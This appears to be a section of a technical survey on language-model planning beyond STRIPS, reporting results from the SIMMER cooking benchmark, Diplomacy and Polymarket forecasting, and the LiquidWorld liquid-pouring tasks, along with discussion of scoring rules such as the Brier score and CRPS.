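*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) is a test in which unlisted consequences matter. It has 77 actions and 262 objects collected from online recipes, and 100 cooking tasks that need about 27 actions each. A program carries out a model's plan step by step and checks preconditions, as a STRIPS checker does. It also tracks changes that the preconditions don't cover. If raw chicken touches a cutting board, the board becomes contaminated, and so does any food that touches it later. In ADL this is a conditional effect.

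Failures can be immediate, where an action is impossible, or latent, where every action works but the result is bad, such as a salad with bacteria from the chicken or a stove left on.

| Model | Plans with any failure (%) | Plans with an immediate failure (%) | Plans with a latent failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 66 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 74 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 85 | 29 |
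| DeepSeek V3 | 99 | 96 | 48 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 99 | 46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 99 | 52 |

Most plans failed because of an impossible action, as in Blocksworld. For example, they often called for picking up an egg while already holding a bowl. A checker that tested only preconditions would have passed some plans that led to an unsafe meal.

To find out what would help, Lu and colleagues changed the instructions to GPT-5.4 and counted failures per plan:

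| Instructions | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Write a plan | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| Track the state before each action | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| Check each action for hazards | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Do both | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Act one step at a time, with feedback from the program | 0.06 | 1.98 |

This is the most direct evidence on how far state tracking carries over. Asking the model to track the state removed 61% of its immediate failures but none of its latent ones. Asking it to look for hazards had nearly the opposite effect. Feedback after each step almost eliminated impossible actions, but latent failures increased because the feedback didn't mention them and the extra actions created more chances for them to occur.

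The latent failures are harder to interpret than a wrong answer about blocks. A model that reuses the cutting board may have lost track of the contamination, or may never have thought about it. The hazard instruction halved these failures without reminding the model to track the state, which suggests that the second explanation is common. The main advantage of a clean test is that it avoids this ambiguity.

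### Chance and other actors

Suppose the robot's hand slips one time in ten, and a slip leaves everything as it was. The correct answer after unstack(C,A) is then a probability distribution over states, with a 90% chance that the hand holds C and a 10% chance that nothing changed. The six-step plan now reaches the goal only 53% of the time. Plans therefore have to be judged by whether they are likely enough to succeed, not by whether they are valid, and a good plan has to include what to do after a slip.

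When the hand sometimes slips, exact matching can't distinguish a model that understands the risk from one that always answers "the hand holds C", because both match the outcome in 90% of trials. A better score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A forecast of 90% then has an average penalty of 0.09, and a forecast of certainty 0.10. The gap is so small that it takes roughly 150 trials to tell the two models apart. A tester who knows how often the hand slips needs only one question, because "90%" is right and "100%" is wrong, but with real events we see only the outcome.

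Other agents make outcomes uncertain even when the rules are fixed. After step 2 of the plan, all three blocks are clear and on the table. If a second hand is equally likely to lift A, lift B, lift C or do nothing, even the best possible forecaster will predict the next state correctly only a quarter of the time on average.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, studied this with the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players write their orders in secret and the orders then take effect together. Given the board and everyone's orders, the rules determine the next board, as in STRIPS. Given only one player's orders, the chance of each next board O is a sum over what the others, whose orders are B, might do:

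```
P(O | history, own orders) = Σ_B P(B | history, own orders) × P(O | history, own orders, B)
```

The second factor is the part that STRIPS tests measure. The first is about predicting people. The researchers asked for the next board with and without the other players' orders, and scored both the whole board and the individual units (armies and fleets):

| Forecaster | Whole board right, all orders known (%) | Whole board right, own orders only (%) | Unit score, all orders known (%) | Unit score, own orders only (%) |
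|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on past games | 65.1 | 20.8 | 97.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | 40.5 | 7.5 | 96.3 | 83.3 |
| Assume that all known orders succeed | 51.1 | 7.7 | 92.1 | 83.0 |
| Copy the old board | 1.7 | 1.7 | 81.5 | 81.5 |

Copying the old board unchanged gets 81.5% on the unit score. Scoring a Blocksworld state atom by atom has the same problem, because it gives credit for facts that didn't change. Without the other players' orders, the best model beats copying by less than three points.

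When the model is given all the orders, the rules fully determine the result, so every mistake is the model's own. The trained Qwen model was right every time in the phases where players' orders rarely interfere with each other, but in only 31% of the movement phases, where they often do. The drop to 20.8% without the orders reflects both the model's weakness and its lack of information. Nobody knows what a perfect forecaster would score, so we can't say how much of the drop a better model could recover.

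The same study includes Polymarket, a website where people trade on future events. There the models predicted how a price would move over the next hour. To score a whole distribution, Ni and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score:

```
CRPS(F, y) = ∫ ( F(x) − [x ≥ y] )² dx
```

F(x) is the predicted probability that the price change is at most x, y is the actual change, and [x ≥ y] is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a price is equally likely to stay the same or rise by 2 cents, a forecast that gives each outcome 50% always scores 0.5, while a forecast that gives one of them 100% scores either 0 or 2, for an average of 1.

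The choice of score changed the ranking. With all the traders' orders in the prompt, GPT-6-Sol correctly predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay the same 55% of the time, compared with 18% for a forecast that the price never changes. But its CRPS, an error measure where lower is better, was 0.55 cents, worse than the 0.37 cents for the no-change forecast. The model apparently often got the direction right but the size of the change wrong.

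### Amounts instead of facts

Quantities cause a different problem, even without any chance. In the LiquidWorld test by Li and Kingsford, vessels hold mixtures of liquids and the only action is to pour a volume v from one vessel into another. The next state follows exactly from the volumes and concentrations. If vessel j has volume vol_j and a liquid makes up the share c_j of it, pouring in v liters from vessel i changes that share to:

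```
c_j' = (vol_j × c_j + v × c_i) / (vol_j + v)
```

But v can be any amount up to what the source vessel holds, so nobody can list all the possible actions. An applicability question would need a range as its answer, and a planner has to solve for v instead of trying the actions one by one. In one of the 189 problems, three vessels each hold 10 liters of a different liquid, and the goal is 5 liters that are 40% the first, 40% the second and 20% the third. The answer is to pour 2, 2 and 1 liters.

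Mistakes are also harder to undo than in Blocksworld. Suppose a model pours 2 liters of the first liquid and 2 liters of the second into the empty vessel, then pours 2 liters of the mixture back into the second vessel. That vessel is full again, but a tenth of its contents is now the first liquid.

Requiring an exact match would fail a plan for a rounding error, so the checker accepts a result if each liquid and the total volume are within 0.05 liters of the goal. Pouring 2.04, 1.97 and 1.02 liters passes. Pouring 2.04, 2.04 and 1.04 liters fails, although each amount is close enough, because the total is 0.12 liters too high. Every plan still clearly passes or fails, but the result now depends on a tolerance that somebody had to choose.

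Li and Kingsford also wrote a prompt based on means-ends analysis, the method Fikes and Nilsson used in their 1971 planner. They instruct the model to find a gap between the current state and the goal, work out the missing amount, and write down the contents of every vessel after each pour. They report that this prompt can improve results for several families of models.

### Which findings carry over

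The clearest finding that also holds outside STRIPS is that small errors build up. In Diplomacy with everyone's orders known, GPT-6-Sol's unit score at the fifth step was 96.4% when it received the true board each time and 83.4% when it had to continue from its own predictions. Training the Qwen model on past games reduced the loss to about four points. Writing out the state also helps outside STRIPS, at least for impossible actions.

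Letting a planner do the search helped GPT-5.4 a lot in PlanBench's worlds, but not on cooking tasks. Lu and colleagues tested the same model with an earlier system that also hands PDDL files to a planner, and it failed all 100 cooking tasks at the planning stage. They blame the translation into PDDL, which couldn't capture the kitchen's implicit constraints. A planner needs explicit rules, and much of the difficulty in a kitchen is knowing what those rules are.

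Several other findings remain untested outside STRIPS. The kitchen and Diplomacy experiments use meaningful names, so we don't know whether models there follow the rules or rely on familiar words. They also don't include questions about what can never happen or what must happen in every plan, the questions language models did worst on in STRIPS. The transformers that recovered STRIPS rules from action sequences were trained on error-free records.

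The studies also differ in their models, prompts and worlds, so a lower score in the kitchen than in Blocksworld could have many causes. A fairer comparison would keep the three blocks and the same model and change one thing per test, as ActionReasoningBench did for indirect effects. A tester could make the hand slip, for example, or hide where C is.
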